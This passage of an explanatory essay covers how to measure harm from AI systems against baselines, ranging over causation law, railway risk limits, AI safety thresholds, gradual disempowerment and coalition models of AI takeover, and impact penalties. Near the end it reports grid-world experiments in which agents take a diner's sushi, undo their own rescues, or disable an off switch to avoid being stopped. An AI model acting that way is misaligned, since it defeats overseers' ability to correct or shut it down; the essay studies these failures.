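The same reply applies to the click maximizer's owner, which could have switched on the weak aligned AI instead and left people at 62. If the weak aligned AI would have kept the rival out just as well, the click maximizer strictly harms people.

Beckers and colleagues also note that whenever an act harms someone without strictly harming them, the alternative would have strictly harmed them. Here the alternative is refusing to deploy. If the company refuses, the rival steps in and people fall to 50, which is below both the default and the 57 they would have had if the company had deployed. Under the same equations, the company would therefore strictly harm people by refusing, though most of us would blame only the rival.

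Richens and colleagues raise an objection of this kind. In their example, Alice keeps her golf clubs, unaware that Eve is about to rob Bob. Eve would not dare to rob him if he were holding a club. The robbery must count as harm, so the default has to be higher than the level the robbery leaves Bob at. But by that default, Alice also harms Bob by keeping her clubs.

### A default action

Richens and colleagues use a *default action* where Beckers and colleagues use a default utility. They measure how much better off the person would have been if the agent had taken the default action, and count the harm as zero if she would have been no better off. When the outcomes are certain, this is

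$$h = \max\{0,\; U(\text{default action}) - U(\text{action taken})\}$$

When outcomes are uncertain, the harm is an average over what might have happened to the same person. For example, suppose half the patients with a disease die without treatment. One drug cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. A second drug cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction. With either drug, 80% of patients survive, so a computer that judges them only by outcomes would rate them equally. But half of the patients killed by the second drug would have recovered without treatment. Compared with no treatment, the second drug therefore has an expected harm of 0.1, and the first has none.

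For the company, the natural default action is to hold back. The rival would then have left people at 50, so deploying does no harm and brings a benefit of 7. This is the replacement baseline again, by which the thief who takes one dollar also does no harm. To handle such cases, Richens and colleagues also define *path-specific harm*, which leaves out effects that pass through a chosen causal route. If we block the route from the company's decision to the rival's, the rival stays inactive in the comparison world, as it did in reality. People would then have had 60, so the company's direct harm is 3. Refusing to deploy harms nobody, because it is the default action and we would be comparing it with itself.

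It is hard to know when to block a route, because the equations for the thief and the mercy killing are identical. Richens and colleagues choose direct harm for the thief and total harm for the mercy killing, because the shooter fired precisely to prevent the torture. Beckers and colleagues object that choosing the paths gives the modeller a lot of freedom to tailor the result. An AI company could use that freedom by saying it deployed precisely to keep the rival out. Requiring the company to report both the direct harm of 3 and the overall benefit of 7 would prevent it from quoting only the figure it preferred.

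Richens and colleagues tried out their measure on aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They took a statistical model, fitted to data from randomised trials, that predicts how much a patient's symptoms improve at each daily dose. The response varies, so some patients do worse on the drug than they would have done without it. With no drug as the default action, the researchers calculated the dose that maximises

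$$V = U - \lambda h$$

where U is the improvement in symptoms, h is the harm, and λ sets how much extra weight harm receives. With λ at 0, the best dose was 19.3 mg a day. With λ at 100, it fell to 17.3 mg. Accepting 0.2% less improvement than the best dose offers halves the expected harm, and accepting 2% less cuts it by 90%. The last small gains in effectiveness therefore come at a high price in harm.

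No patient took these doses as part of the experiment. The results also depend on the model's assumptions about how the same person would have fared on another dose, which no trial can observe. The default was easy to choose because drug trials already compare patients with a placebo group, but there is no such customary comparison for deploying an AI system.

### The baseline inside the default

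The main objection to both definitions is that a default utility of 60, or a default action of holding back, looks like another baseline, and someone has to choose it by judging what people are entitled to expect.

Beckers and colleagues accept this and regard it as a strength. They suggest that a customer who leaves no tip harms an American waiter, because the waiter can expect one and depends on it, but does no harm in a European country where nobody expects a tip. The causal structure is the same in both cases, and only the default differs. Beckers and colleagues offer no general method for choosing the default and say that reasonable people can disagree about it. If a family and a doctor disagree about whether euthanasia harmed a patient, they can at least use the definition to identify what they disagree about.

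Richens and colleagues treat the default action as part of the question being asked, and deny that it has to be the morally right one. They think harm, like a drug's effectiveness, can only be judged against a stated comparison. Suppose a doctor follows the official guidelines and the patient dies of an allergic reaction to the treatment. If the default is to follow the guidelines, the doctor did no harm, which Beckers and colleagues consider plainly wrong. Richens and colleagues reply that anyone asking whether the treatment hurt the patient would compare it with no treatment.

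Both answers still need a baseline, but the causal condition makes the choice of baseline matter less. The table shows the results of applying Beckers and colleagues' definition to the company's two systems, assuming that the company's only alternative in each case is to switch on nothing.

| Default utility | Weak aligned AI (62) | Click maximizer (57) |
|---|---|---|
| 100, the early 21st century | No harm | Harm |
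| 60, just before the deployment | No harm | Harm |
| 50, what the rival would leave | No harm | No harm |

When we simply compared today's world with the early 21st century, the aligned AI failed because it left people 38 points short. Here it passes even with a default of 100, because switching it on did not cause the shortfall. People who disagree about whether the default should be 60 or 100 can still agree about both systems, and the waiting rival doesn't matter to either side.

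A company can still use the excuse by choosing a low default, however. Beckers and colleagues discuss a case in which Veronica breaks Betty's arm while pulling her out of a fast-moving river. If the default is that Betty drowns, the rescue did her no harm. They call this default "quite defensible", since getting out alive is presumably all that matters to her. A company that believes a rival is about to ruin the world could say that everyone is in Betty's position, and set the default at 50 or even 0. The best reply is that people are entitled to expect other companies not to harm them, and that no such expectation applies to a river. This reply is a moral argument, so the critics are right that the choice of default depends on moral argument.

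Like a fixed historical baseline, a default utility can be too low for a real loss to count as harm. Richens and colleagues give the example of a thief who steals half of a lottery winner's money. Their own definition avoids the problem because it compares what the winner has left with what the winner would have had without the theft.

### When nobody can tell which cause it was

Both definitions require us to know how the events are connected. In real disputes, the evidence often can't show which of several possible causes did the damage, and the but-for test then fails for a different reason. English judges faced this problem in cases about mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, usually decades after the person breathed it in.

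In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), the workers had breathed asbestos dust while working for more than one employer, and each employer had negligently failed to protect them. Medical science could not determine which employer's dust had caused a worker's cancer. The Court of Appeal rejected the claims because no worker could show that he would probably have stayed healthy if one particular employer had not been negligent. The House of Lords reversed that decision, holding that a worker need only prove that an employer had materially increased his risk of the disease.

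Four years later, in *Barker v Corus*, the Lords decided that each employer should pay only in proportion to the risk it had created. Parliament reversed that result for mesothelioma within months, so a victim can recover the full sum from any one of the employers. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), the victim had only one negligent employer, and the rest of her exposure came from the general air. The Supreme Court held the employer liable even though it had raised her risk by only 18%, which means she had about a 15% chance of staying healthy if it had not been negligent.

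These judgments created an exception to the but-for test, which English courts still use for most injuries. But similar uncertainty could easily arise with AI. Suppose a criminal gets advice on an attack from three companies' chatbots, and investigators can't tell whose advice made it possible. Under a strict but-for test, such as a literal reading of Meta's critical threshold, all three companies might escape responsibility. Under the rule in *Fairchild*, each would be responsible for the risk it had added. No employer in that case could defend itself by pointing out that the others had been negligent too.

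### Limits that subtract nothing

Once the law attaches responsibility to risk, it can also set an absolute limit in advance, which allows a system to cause a certain amount of harm and no more, whatever would have happened without it. European railway engineers have both absolute limits and a comparative rule, GAMAB, which requires a new system to be at least as good as existing ones. A railway decision in EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, similarly introduced the first common safety targets so that no member state's current level of railway safety would fall.

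The main absolute rule is called MEM, for *minimum endogenous mortality*. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2015), a draft European standard, covers it in the same annex as GAMAB, which it calls GAME. MEM starts from the death rate of the age group least likely to die, children between 5 and 15, which engineers conventionally put at 2 in 10,000 a year. It assumes that each person is exposed to about 20 technical systems, and allows each system a twentieth of that rate:

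$$\frac{2 \times 10^{-4}}{20} = 10^{-5} \text{ deaths per person per year}$$

Either rule can be the stricter one. If an old railway system kills 5 in 100,000 of its users each year and its replacement would kill 3 in 100,000, the replacement passes GAMAB but fails MEM, which allows only 1 in 100,000. If the old system kills 1 in a million and the new one would kill 5 in a million, the new one passes MEM but fails GAMAB. MEM also depends partly on history, since its figure of 2 in 10,000 is based on past child deaths in Europe, which have since become rarer. But nobody subtracts that figure from a system's risk, so a system doesn't look safer when the others around it are dangerous.

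European rules let railway companies show that a risk is acceptable by following a code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one, or estimating the risk explicitly (van Veen, *Is it safe enough?*, 2014). If the failure of a technical system could directly cause a catastrophe, companies need not reduce the risk further once the failure rate is at or below one in a billion per operating hour. Van Veen notes that the method is designed for changes to an existing railway, which is presumed to be safe. That presumption makes it reasonable to require that a new railway system be at least as safe as the existing one, a principle known as GAMAB, but few people would presume that the AI systems already on the market are safe.

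Other dangerous industries have fixed limits too. Ziosi and colleagues report that the American aviation regulator allows failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. For British nuclear plants, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, operators must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable, a principle known as ALARP.

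### Proposals for AI

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI developers promised to define thresholds above which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. Sixteen developers signed, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), and 27 nations and the European Union signed a related statement. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an international campaign, also advocates clear and verifiable limits on risks that everyone considers unacceptable.

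Most developers' thresholds describe what a model can do, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon. Ziosi and colleagues point out that these capabilities are only a proxy for risk, because the likelihood and severity of harm also depend on factors outside the model, such as who wants to carry out an attack.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to derive common minimum standards that would apply to every company. For each way of misusing a model, they multiply the number of attempts in a year by the chance of success and the damage per success:

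$$E[H] = N \times P \times h$$

The researchers then subtract the harm that would happen without AI, so their proposal retains a baseline even though it is meant to stop companies from matching the laxest competitor. For cybercrime, they use an estimate that it would cost the world about $500 billion a year without AI (range $100 billion to $1 trillion). They compare the harm that AI adds with a benchmark of $1 billion, borrowed from a Californian law that applies it to single incidents. If the limit covered all cybercrime, the harm without AI would already be about 500 times the limit, so even a harmless chatbot would fail.

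An absolute limit on a system therefore has to apply to the harm that system causes, so it requires a test of causation. Investigators can usually tell whether a train crash killed someone, but it's much harder to tell whether a criminal succeeded because of a chatbot's advice.

Using illustrative figures for a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, Anterola and colleagues calculate that the company would have to cut effective access to about 1.5% of what a public release allows to stay under the benchmark of $1 billion a year. This implies that a public release would add roughly $67 billion a year. They warn that many of the inputs are their own assumptions. The conclusion that a public release would exceed the benchmark holds even if cybercrime costs only $100 billion, but the 1.5% figure is much less certain.

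Their lowest threshold for cyberattacks doesn't depend on the dollar figures. It requires stronger safeguards once a model, given a fixed computing budget, can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network at a rate distinguishable from zero. No model released before 2026 had completed the attack. GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six of ten. Both models date from April 2026, three months before the proposal appeared. This threshold doesn't subtract a baseline, but it measures ability rather than harm, and the researchers say it should inform release decisions but not settle them.

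For biological weapons, they found the evidence too limited to support any number. For AI that automates AI research, they propose looking for a break in the trend of AI progress, which makes the earlier trend the baseline.

### Why the total is hard to estimate

Williams and colleagues say developers find absolute risk harder to measure than marginal risk mainly because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, and there is little evidence about them. The difference between two models' scores on the same test may still be informative, even if nobody knows how likely either model is to cause a disaster.

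Testing alone can't show that a system meets a very strict limit on failures. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would have to watch it run for about 3 billion hours (340,000 years) without a failure. They can spread those hours over many copies, but only if the system and its surroundings stay the same. For older technologies, they can often combine the known failure rates of individual parts. Van Veen warns that when a system is entirely new, most of the data are educated guesses, and people can only identify the risks they can imagine.

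AI adds its own difficulties. Ziosi and colleagues explain that a test may understate a model's abilities if the testers give it fewer attempts, less computing power or worse tools than later users will. Loss of control has no relevant history from which to estimate its frequency. Harms such as discrimination are hard to express as a probability multiplied by a severity, and people may take an official-looking score as a sign that the risk is better understood than it is. It is also unclear how to combine the risks into a verdict on the whole model, or whether one unacceptable risk should be enough to fail it.

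Regulators can partly allow for this uncertainty by requiring a safety margin. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires one, but Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave it out. Suppose the limit for some disaster is a 1 in 100,000 chance a year, and experts' estimates for a model range from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000. On a scale of powers of ten, the middle of that range is exactly at the limit. A regulator who wants a margin would refuse the model until its developer could bring down the highest credible estimates, which would put the burden of the uncertainty on the developer rather than the public.

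## Whether harms too small to count separately add up

The railway rule MEM divides its total allowance among the 20 or so systems that each person encounters. The 98% tolerance that Turner and Collman agreed on has no such divisor, so the losses compound. After 35 systems that each take the full 2%, the remaining fraction of attainable utility is

$$0.98^{35} \approx 0.49$$

People would have less than half of what they started with, although every system had passed. Alaga and Chen's warning about models that each look safe has the same form. To keep the total loss within 2%, whoever set the limit would have to let each of the 35 systems reduce people's attainable utility by only about 0.06%, and would need to know in advance how many systems were coming. With a margin of 0.01%, one of the figures Collman said he could accept, it would take nearly 7,000 systems to halve people's attainable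 utility.

This calculation gives the largest loss the test permits. It assumes that every system uses its full allowance, that the losses all fall on the same goals and that no system offsets another's losses. Suppose instead that there are ten goals, and ten systems each take 2% from a different goal and add 1% to the other nine. Every goal ends up about 7% higher. Strict non-obstruction would have blocked all ten systems, because each one made somebody worse off when it arrived. So judging each system against the world just before it can hide a large gain as well as a large loss. To find out which has happened, someone has to compare the world before the series with the world after it.

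### A product that people use and would pay to abolish

The two comparisons gave opposite answers in a study of TikTok and Instagram. For *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), the economists Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked more than 1,000 American college students in 2023 to put a price on the two apps.

Each student first named the payment they would need to deactivate their own account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. The researchers would later draw a sum at random, and a student would receive the offer only if it met the price they had named. Students who asked for too much could therefore miss a payment they would have accepted, and those who asked for too little could be underpaid. The students then named a price for leaving if the other participants at their university were also asked to leave in return for money. Finally, they said how much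 money they would require, or give up, for a deactivation that covered every participant at their university, including themselves. The researchers told them, truthfully, that this mass deactivation would go ahead if two-thirds of the university's students signed up.

The table gives the averages for current users, from the same researchers' later account, *Product market traps in social media* (2026).

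| Four weeks without the platform | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment wanted for leaving alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment wanted if other participants are asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Amount users would pay for all participants to leave | $24 | $6 |

The average TikTok user is $55 better off than if they alone left, and $24 worse off than if everyone left. If these averages described one person, a student who left alone would be $79 worse off than on a campus without TikTok, and using the app would recover $55 of that loss. For Instagram, the loss would be $53, and using the app would recover $47. The $55 figure for TikTok corresponds to the not-deployed baseline applied to a single account, while the $24 figure comes from a comparison with the campus as it was before anyone joined.

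Each student does little of this damage. If someone who leaves the platform alone loses $79, and 10,000 users are equally responsible, each user accounts for less than a cent of the loss. People who stayed despite wishing the platform didn't exist most often said they were afraid of missing out.

Only 5% of the students preferred a world without navigation apps, which have no social side, so they did not simply dislike apps. The amounts are less certain than their signs. The 2023 working paper put the payments for a mass deactivation at $28 and $10. Students also thought the Instagram deactivation had only about a 45% chance of happening, and those who thought it more likely valued the platform more negatively, so the averages may understate how negative its value is.

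The evidence is less clear on which platform is the worse trap. With money at stake, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on the platform's existence. But when asked directly whether they would prefer a world without it, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said yes. Four weeks without an app on one campus is also a much smaller change than abolishing it, and college students may differ from everyone else.

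### Losing influence one sensible decision at a time

The students stayed in the trap even though they had noticed it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger one, in which people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and government without any AI seizing power.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't run without people. Companies need workers, who spend their wages as customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In the United States, about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century. To illustrate what can happen when this dependence weakens, they point to states that live mainly on oil revenue, which need less from their citizens and tend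 to be less responsive to them.

If AI can do nearly all of this work better and more cheaply, an employer or government that insists on using people will fall behind its competitors. Each replacement makes sense to whoever orders it. Attempts to repair one system may weaken another. For example, if a government taxes AI companies to support citizens who have lost their jobs, those citizens come to depend on a government that no longer needs them.

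On this account, the losses need not come in equal steps of 2%. Automating one more industry hardly affects a government's need for its citizens while most tax revenue still comes from wages, but automating the last few industries could end that need. A regulator who tested one system at a time might record small losses for years and then a very large one, when people had little power left to respond.

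People might also be richer throughout, a version Kulveit and colleagues call *relative disempowerment*. Someone who wants a bigger house and better health would then have a higher attainable utility than in the early 21st century, while someone who wants to change how the economy works would have a lower one. Even if everyone agreed on the baseline, the verdict would depend on which goals the set S includes.

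The argument describes how the loss could happen but gives no probability for it. It assumes that AI will replace people in almost every role, rather than move them into new ones as earlier machines did, and that competition will defeat efforts to keep people involved. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, disputes the second assumption, objecting that such scenarios include only feedback that makes the loss worse and that their societies slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People have often fought over new technologies and changed their course.

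Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and resist. They argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and governments with automated police could suppress protest. This explains why late resistance might fail, but Jedlička's point is stronger for the early stages, when companies and governments still need people. He doesn't estimate how effective resistance would be.

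### Counting who can decide

If late resistance is likely to fail, people need a way to notice the loss early. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, proposes one based on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. It calls a coalition *decisive* if its members can settle a question by agreeing with one another. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it being decisive. The paper proposes tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

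A hypothetical committee of five decides by majority vote and replaces its human members with AI systems one at a time. Any three members are just enough to win a vote, so there are ten minimal decisive coalitions at every stage.

| Human members | Minimal coalitions with only humans | Minimal coalitions with only AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |

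The replacements change the composition of the minimal coalitions but not their number or size. The first replacement removes six all-human coalitions, the second removes three, and the third removes one. After the third, the humans can no longer decide anything without an AI system's agreement, even though it looks like the smallest change when each committee is compared with the one just before it.

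Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways AI can reduce human agency: people lose their places in decisions, AI systems gain places of their own, or AI systems control which options people see. The committee's replacements combine the first two. The table would not show the third, because five humans could keep all their votes while an AI system chose what they voted on.

The model also has an end state, in which a single minimal coalition decides everything. A human dictator would meet that condition too, so it identifies concentrated power, and only the coalition's membership shows whether AI holds it. The mathematics doesn't establish that the world is heading there, and it can't establish on its own that the change would be irreversible. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives practical reasons to expect irreversibility: the AI systems would have to agree to return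 power, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing the systems would be costly.

Moon and Boudreaux recommend tracking the human share of decisive coalitions over time and considering a minimum share for government, the military and critical infrastructure. Tracking requires a fixed starting point and a minimum is an absolute limit, so neither resets when a new system is introduced.

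### Losses and gains in current use

Boudreaux said in June that he and his colleagues were still developing "agency audits" to apply these ideas to new models. Some evidence about individual users already exists. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions (*Who's in Charge?*).

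About 1 conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs. Signs that beliefs had actually become distorted appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of distorted actions in 0.018%. Some users, for instance, sent personal messages that Claude had written and later regretted sending them. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion.

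If severe cases were spread evenly, someone who had three conversations a day would encounter one about every 14 months, but they probably aren't, because the potential for distortion was higher among users who seemed vulnerable or dependent on the AI. Sharma and colleagues argue that repeated episodes compound, since a person who acts on distorted beliefs ends up in circumstances that reflect them. Their method can't test this, because it rates each conversation separately. Among conversations on which users had sent feedback, the problem became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kind of person who sends feedback may have changed. Users also rated conversations with the problem higher than average, so a developer that relied on ratings could miss it.

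People may also lose skills. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites studies linking sustained AI use to declines in critical thinking and vigilance, which people need to supervise AI. Losing other skills matters less. As Sharma and colleagues point out, a traveller who has GPS but can no longer navigate by the stars has not lost any power to act on their values.

Gains compound as quickly as losses, so if 35 systems each added 2%, attainable utility would double. Anthropic says that when Claude influences people's personal decisions, the effect is helpful in the vast majority of cases and often empowering. Boudreaux, who worries about lost agency, says his own agency has grown in many ways because AI lets him write apps and build simulations.

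In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and observation at home and at work. Participants most often reported a greater ability to shape their own lives. A woman in Singapore credited AI with improving how she communicated at work, which she thought had brought her more respect and higher pay. An American was relieved to have help with data analysis, but caught himself wanting to ask a chatbot to do a simple sum.

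Participants less often felt better able to deal with institutions, and one German said she felt powerless over what AI would do to society. Relative disempowerment would feel roughly like this to the people experiencing it, with personal goals easier to reach and collective ones no easier. But these are feelings reported by a small group of daily users, and the study did not include people who had tried chatbots and given up.

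Nobody has yet put these gains and losses on a common scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists among the evidence gaps how to measure the severity and prevalence of emerging risks.

### Who is responsible for a joint loss

Even a perfect measurement of the total harm would not settle which system was responsible for it. Suppose two systems are running, attainable utility has fallen from 100 to 60, and either system would have caused the whole fall by itself. Switching off just one would leave people at 60, so each adds 0 to the harm done by the other, and neither counts as harmful under the not-deployed baseline. This is *overdetermination*, in which two or more causes operate together and each is sufficient alone. In preemption, by contrast, one of the causes has not yet operated.

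In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit describes two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. Neither made him worse off, given what the other did, but Parfit thought it absurd to conclude that neither acted wrongly. He argued that an act that makes no difference by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. He defined the group that does the harm as the smallest one whose members could have prevented it by all acting differently. That group includes both gunmen but not a passer-by, whose conduct would have changed nothing.

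For the two AI systems, Parfit's approach compares the actual world with one where both systems are off, rather than one where only one is off. Neither developer can then cite the other as an excuse. Sometimes there is more than one smallest group. Suppose ten systems are running, and eight are enough to make people lose the 40 points. Any three developers could have prevented the loss by holding back, so there are 120 possible groups. Every developer belongs to some of them, so perhaps all ten acted wrongly, but this gives no way to divide the 40 points among them.

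The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a method of division in 1953. Imagine that the systems arrive one at a time, charge each with the loss it adds on arrival, and average the charges over every possible order. If c is the loss that a set of systems causes, system A's share is

$$\varphi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[c(A) - c(\text{neither})] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[c(A, B) - c(B)] = \tfrac{1}{2}(40) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0) = 20$$

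System B's share is also 20. These shares, called *Shapley values*, always add up to the total. In the earlier example of three developers racing to build superintelligence, each could say that it added only 2.88 percentage points to an 89.28% chance that everyone dies. Each developer's Shapley value is 29.76 points, the average of the 72, 14.4 and 2.88 points that a developer would add by arriving first, second or third.

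A share of past harm can be a bad guide to what to do next. The developer of system A may be responsible for 20 points, but if it switches A off while B keeps running, people are no better off. Parfit made a similar objection to giving people equal shares of the credit for a joint achievement. Suppose four people must stand on a platform to save 100 trapped miners. You could be one of them, or you could save ten other people while somebody else takes your place on the platform. Equal shares would credit you with 25 lives for joining the rescue, which seems better than ten. But the miners will be saved either way, so 110 people live if you save the ten and only 100 if you join the rescue.

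Companies could also manipulate how the harm is divided. Suppose the owner of A splits it between two subsidiaries, so that A's half of the damage requires both. The Shapley value then assigns 6.7 points to each subsidiary and 26.7 to B. The owner's total falls from 20 to 13.3, the share of B's developer rises by the same amount, and nothing changes for anyone else. Someone has to decide which systems count as one before doing the calculation.

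The formula doesn't account for fault either. If A's developer had tested carefully and B's had ignored warnings, each would still get 20 points. The formula also averages over orders of arrival that never happened. If A had already done all the damage in the year before B arrived, many people would blame A's developer alone.

Each share also depends on a baseline, because c(neither) describes a world with none of the systems. If ordinary progress would have raised attainable utility to 108 in that world, the loss to divide is 48 and each share becomes 24. Each added system doubles the number of imagined worlds to estimate, so ten systems require 1,024 and 35 require more than 34 billion.

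A court can sometimes compensate a victim without first deciding each defendant's share of the responsibility. In mesothelioma cases, for example, English courts can make one negligent employer pay in full. That protects the victim if the other employers have gone bankrupt, and the employers can argue afterwards about how to split the payment.

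## What an AI does when it is trained to stay close to a baseline

Courts use a baseline to judge harm after it has happened, but designers can use one earlier by training an AI to keep the world close to it. If the baseline is bad, the AI will change the world to improve its score, whereas a regulator using a bad baseline would reach the wrong verdict. Researchers encountered this problem in the late 2010s while trying to stop AIs from breaking things by accident, and most of the early evidence comes from simulated worlds only a few squares wide.

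### Subtracting points for changing the world

In *reinforcement learning*, an AI learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, a score that its designers specify. If they reward a robot only for crossing a room quickly, it will walk straight through a vase that stands in its way. They could subtract points for broken vases, but they can't list everything else the robot should leave alone. An *impact penalty* instead subtracts points for changing the world at all. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give a general formula that covers most versions:

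$$R(s_t) = R_{\text{spec}}(s_t) - \lambda \cdot d(s_t, b)$$

Here s_t is the state of the world at time t, and R(s_t) is the reward the AI receives for it. R_spec is the reward the designers wrote for the task. The baseline, b, is another state of the world, and d measures how far the actual state is from it. The number λ, which is zero or more, sets how much reward the AI loses for each unit of distance.

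Suppose the robot earns 10 points for crossing the room, loses 1 point if it detours around the vase, and moves a distance of 2 from the baseline if it breaks the vase. If λ, the weight on that distance, is 0, the robot breaks the vase. If λ is 1, breaking the vase leaves 8 points and the detour leaves 9, so the robot walks around. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) contrasts this task with making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. If the omelette earns the same 10 points and the broken eggs count as the same distance of 2, the robot still cooks when λ is 1 but gives up when λ is above 5.

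The designers also have to choose d. The simplest measure is how hard it would be to return to the baseline, but it gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, since neither can be undone. Krakovna and colleagues proposed *relative reachability*, which looks at every possible state of the world and averages how much harder each has become to reach than it would be from the baseline. Turner, before he wrote about non-obstruction, had worked with two colleagues on a similar measure called *attainable utility preservation*. It uses a set of goals, 𝓡, in place of the possible states:

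$$d(s_t, b) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|} \sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \left| V_r(b) - V_r(s_t) \right|$$

V_r is how well the AI could achieve goal r from a given state. It resembles the attainable utility in Turner's later inequality, but measures the AI's abilities rather than people's. It also counts gains as well as losses, so an AI that makes itself more powerful loses points.

### Sushi and a vase on a conveyor belt

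Researchers have mainly used three baselines. The *starting-state baseline* is the world as it was when the AI began. The *inaction baseline* is the world as it would be now if the AI had never acted. The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the world as it would be now if the AI had taken all its earlier actions but done nothing instead of its latest one.

In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein used as their baseline a world in which nobody ever switches the AI on. Later researchers mostly used one in which the AI is present but idle. Lindner and colleagues note that the two can differ, because the mere presence of an AI may affect its surroundings. For example, the staff of an office that buys a cleaning robot may stop sweeping. If the robot then stands idle, the floor gets dirtier than it would have if the office had never bought the robot.

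Krakovna and colleagues compared the baselines by training a simple learning program in several small grid worlds. They tried eight values of λ for each penalty, kept the best, and averaged the results over 20 runs. A score of 1 meant the program behaved as they wanted, and 0 meant it showed the fault they were testing for.

In one world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry diner. The robot earns 50 points for reaching a certain square, and it needs the same number of steps whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. With no penalty, it scored 0.8, so it usually left the dish alone. With the starting-state baseline and either relative reachability or attainable utility, it scored 0 because it took the diner's food away. The world started with an uneaten dish, and eating can't be reversed, so the robot would have been penalized if the diner ate the sushi. Krakovna and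 colleagues call this behavior *interference*. The interference disappeared with both inaction baselines, since the diner eats the sushi in those comparison worlds too.

In another world, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the robot earns 50 points for taking it off. With the inaction baseline, many versions of the penalty led to *offsetting*, in which the robot rescued the vase, collected the points and then put the vase back on the belt. It did this because the vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing, so the robot kept losing points while the vase was intact. With the stepwise baseline, the robot never offset. It lost points for the rescue only once, when it earned the reward, and couldn't get them back by returning the vase to the belt.

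A smaller λ would not have fixed either problem. The two routes past the sushi are equally long, and the robot with the vase has already collected its 50 points, so even a tiny penalty determines the robot's behavior in both cases.

The researchers also tested a world in which a robot can disable its off switch to avoid being stopped before it reaches its goal. With the inaction baseline, the robot disabled the switch when relative reachability or attainable utility counted only losses, because it lost nothing by staying on. It left the switch alone when the measures counted gains too.

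### A door left open

The stepwise baseline needs a forecast to catch delayed damage. If a robot puts a vase on a moving belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, it breaks in the baseline too. Researchers therefore compare two predicted futures, one in which the AI takes its latest action and then does nothing more, and one in which it skips that action and also does nothing afterwards.

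This creates a new problem, which Lindner and colleagues illustrate with an example from Krakovna's later work. Someone sends a robot out shopping. The robot has to open the front door, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over and break a vase inside. If the vase is worth 5 points, the robot loses 5 points when it opens the door, because the forecast now includes a broken vase. Closing the door would save the vase but would not give the points back, so the robot has no reason to do it. If the penalty counts gains as well as losses, the robot loses another 5 points for closing the door, because the vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing at that moment.

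The table shows what each baseline encourages. The sushi and belt columns list faults seen in the experiments, while the door column follows from the formula.

| Baseline | Sushi on its way to a diner | Vase rescued from the belt | Door opened on the way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the sushi away | Leaves the vase safe | Has a reason to close it |
| Inaction since the start | Leaves the sushi alone | May put the vase back | Has a reason to close it |
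| Inaction for the latest step | Leaves the sushi alone | Leaves the vase safe | Has no reason to close it |

Lindner and colleagues explain that people want an AI to undo actions that were only a means to its task, such as opening the door, but not the task's intended result, such as saving the vase. None of the baselines distinguishes between the two. Krakovna had suggested keeping the inaction baseline and rewarding the AI for as long as its task stays done, so that it would lose more than it gained by putting the vase back. Lindner and colleagues saw three drawbacks. A reward that large might lead the AI to ignore other damage, many tasks have no clear moment of completion, and an AI that keeps earning reward has a reason to avoid being shut down. In 2021 they regarded offsetting as an unsolved problem.

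### When doing nothing is dangerous

A cleaning robot can safely stop at any moment, but an AI driving a car on a highway can't. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a car on a winding road, where doing nothing always leads to a crash. In the stepwise comparison world, the car crashes, so the AI loses no points for spilling coffee over the seats. Turner's condition has the same weakness when people are doomed even with the AI off. If the penalty counts gains, the AI also loses points for keeping the car on the road.

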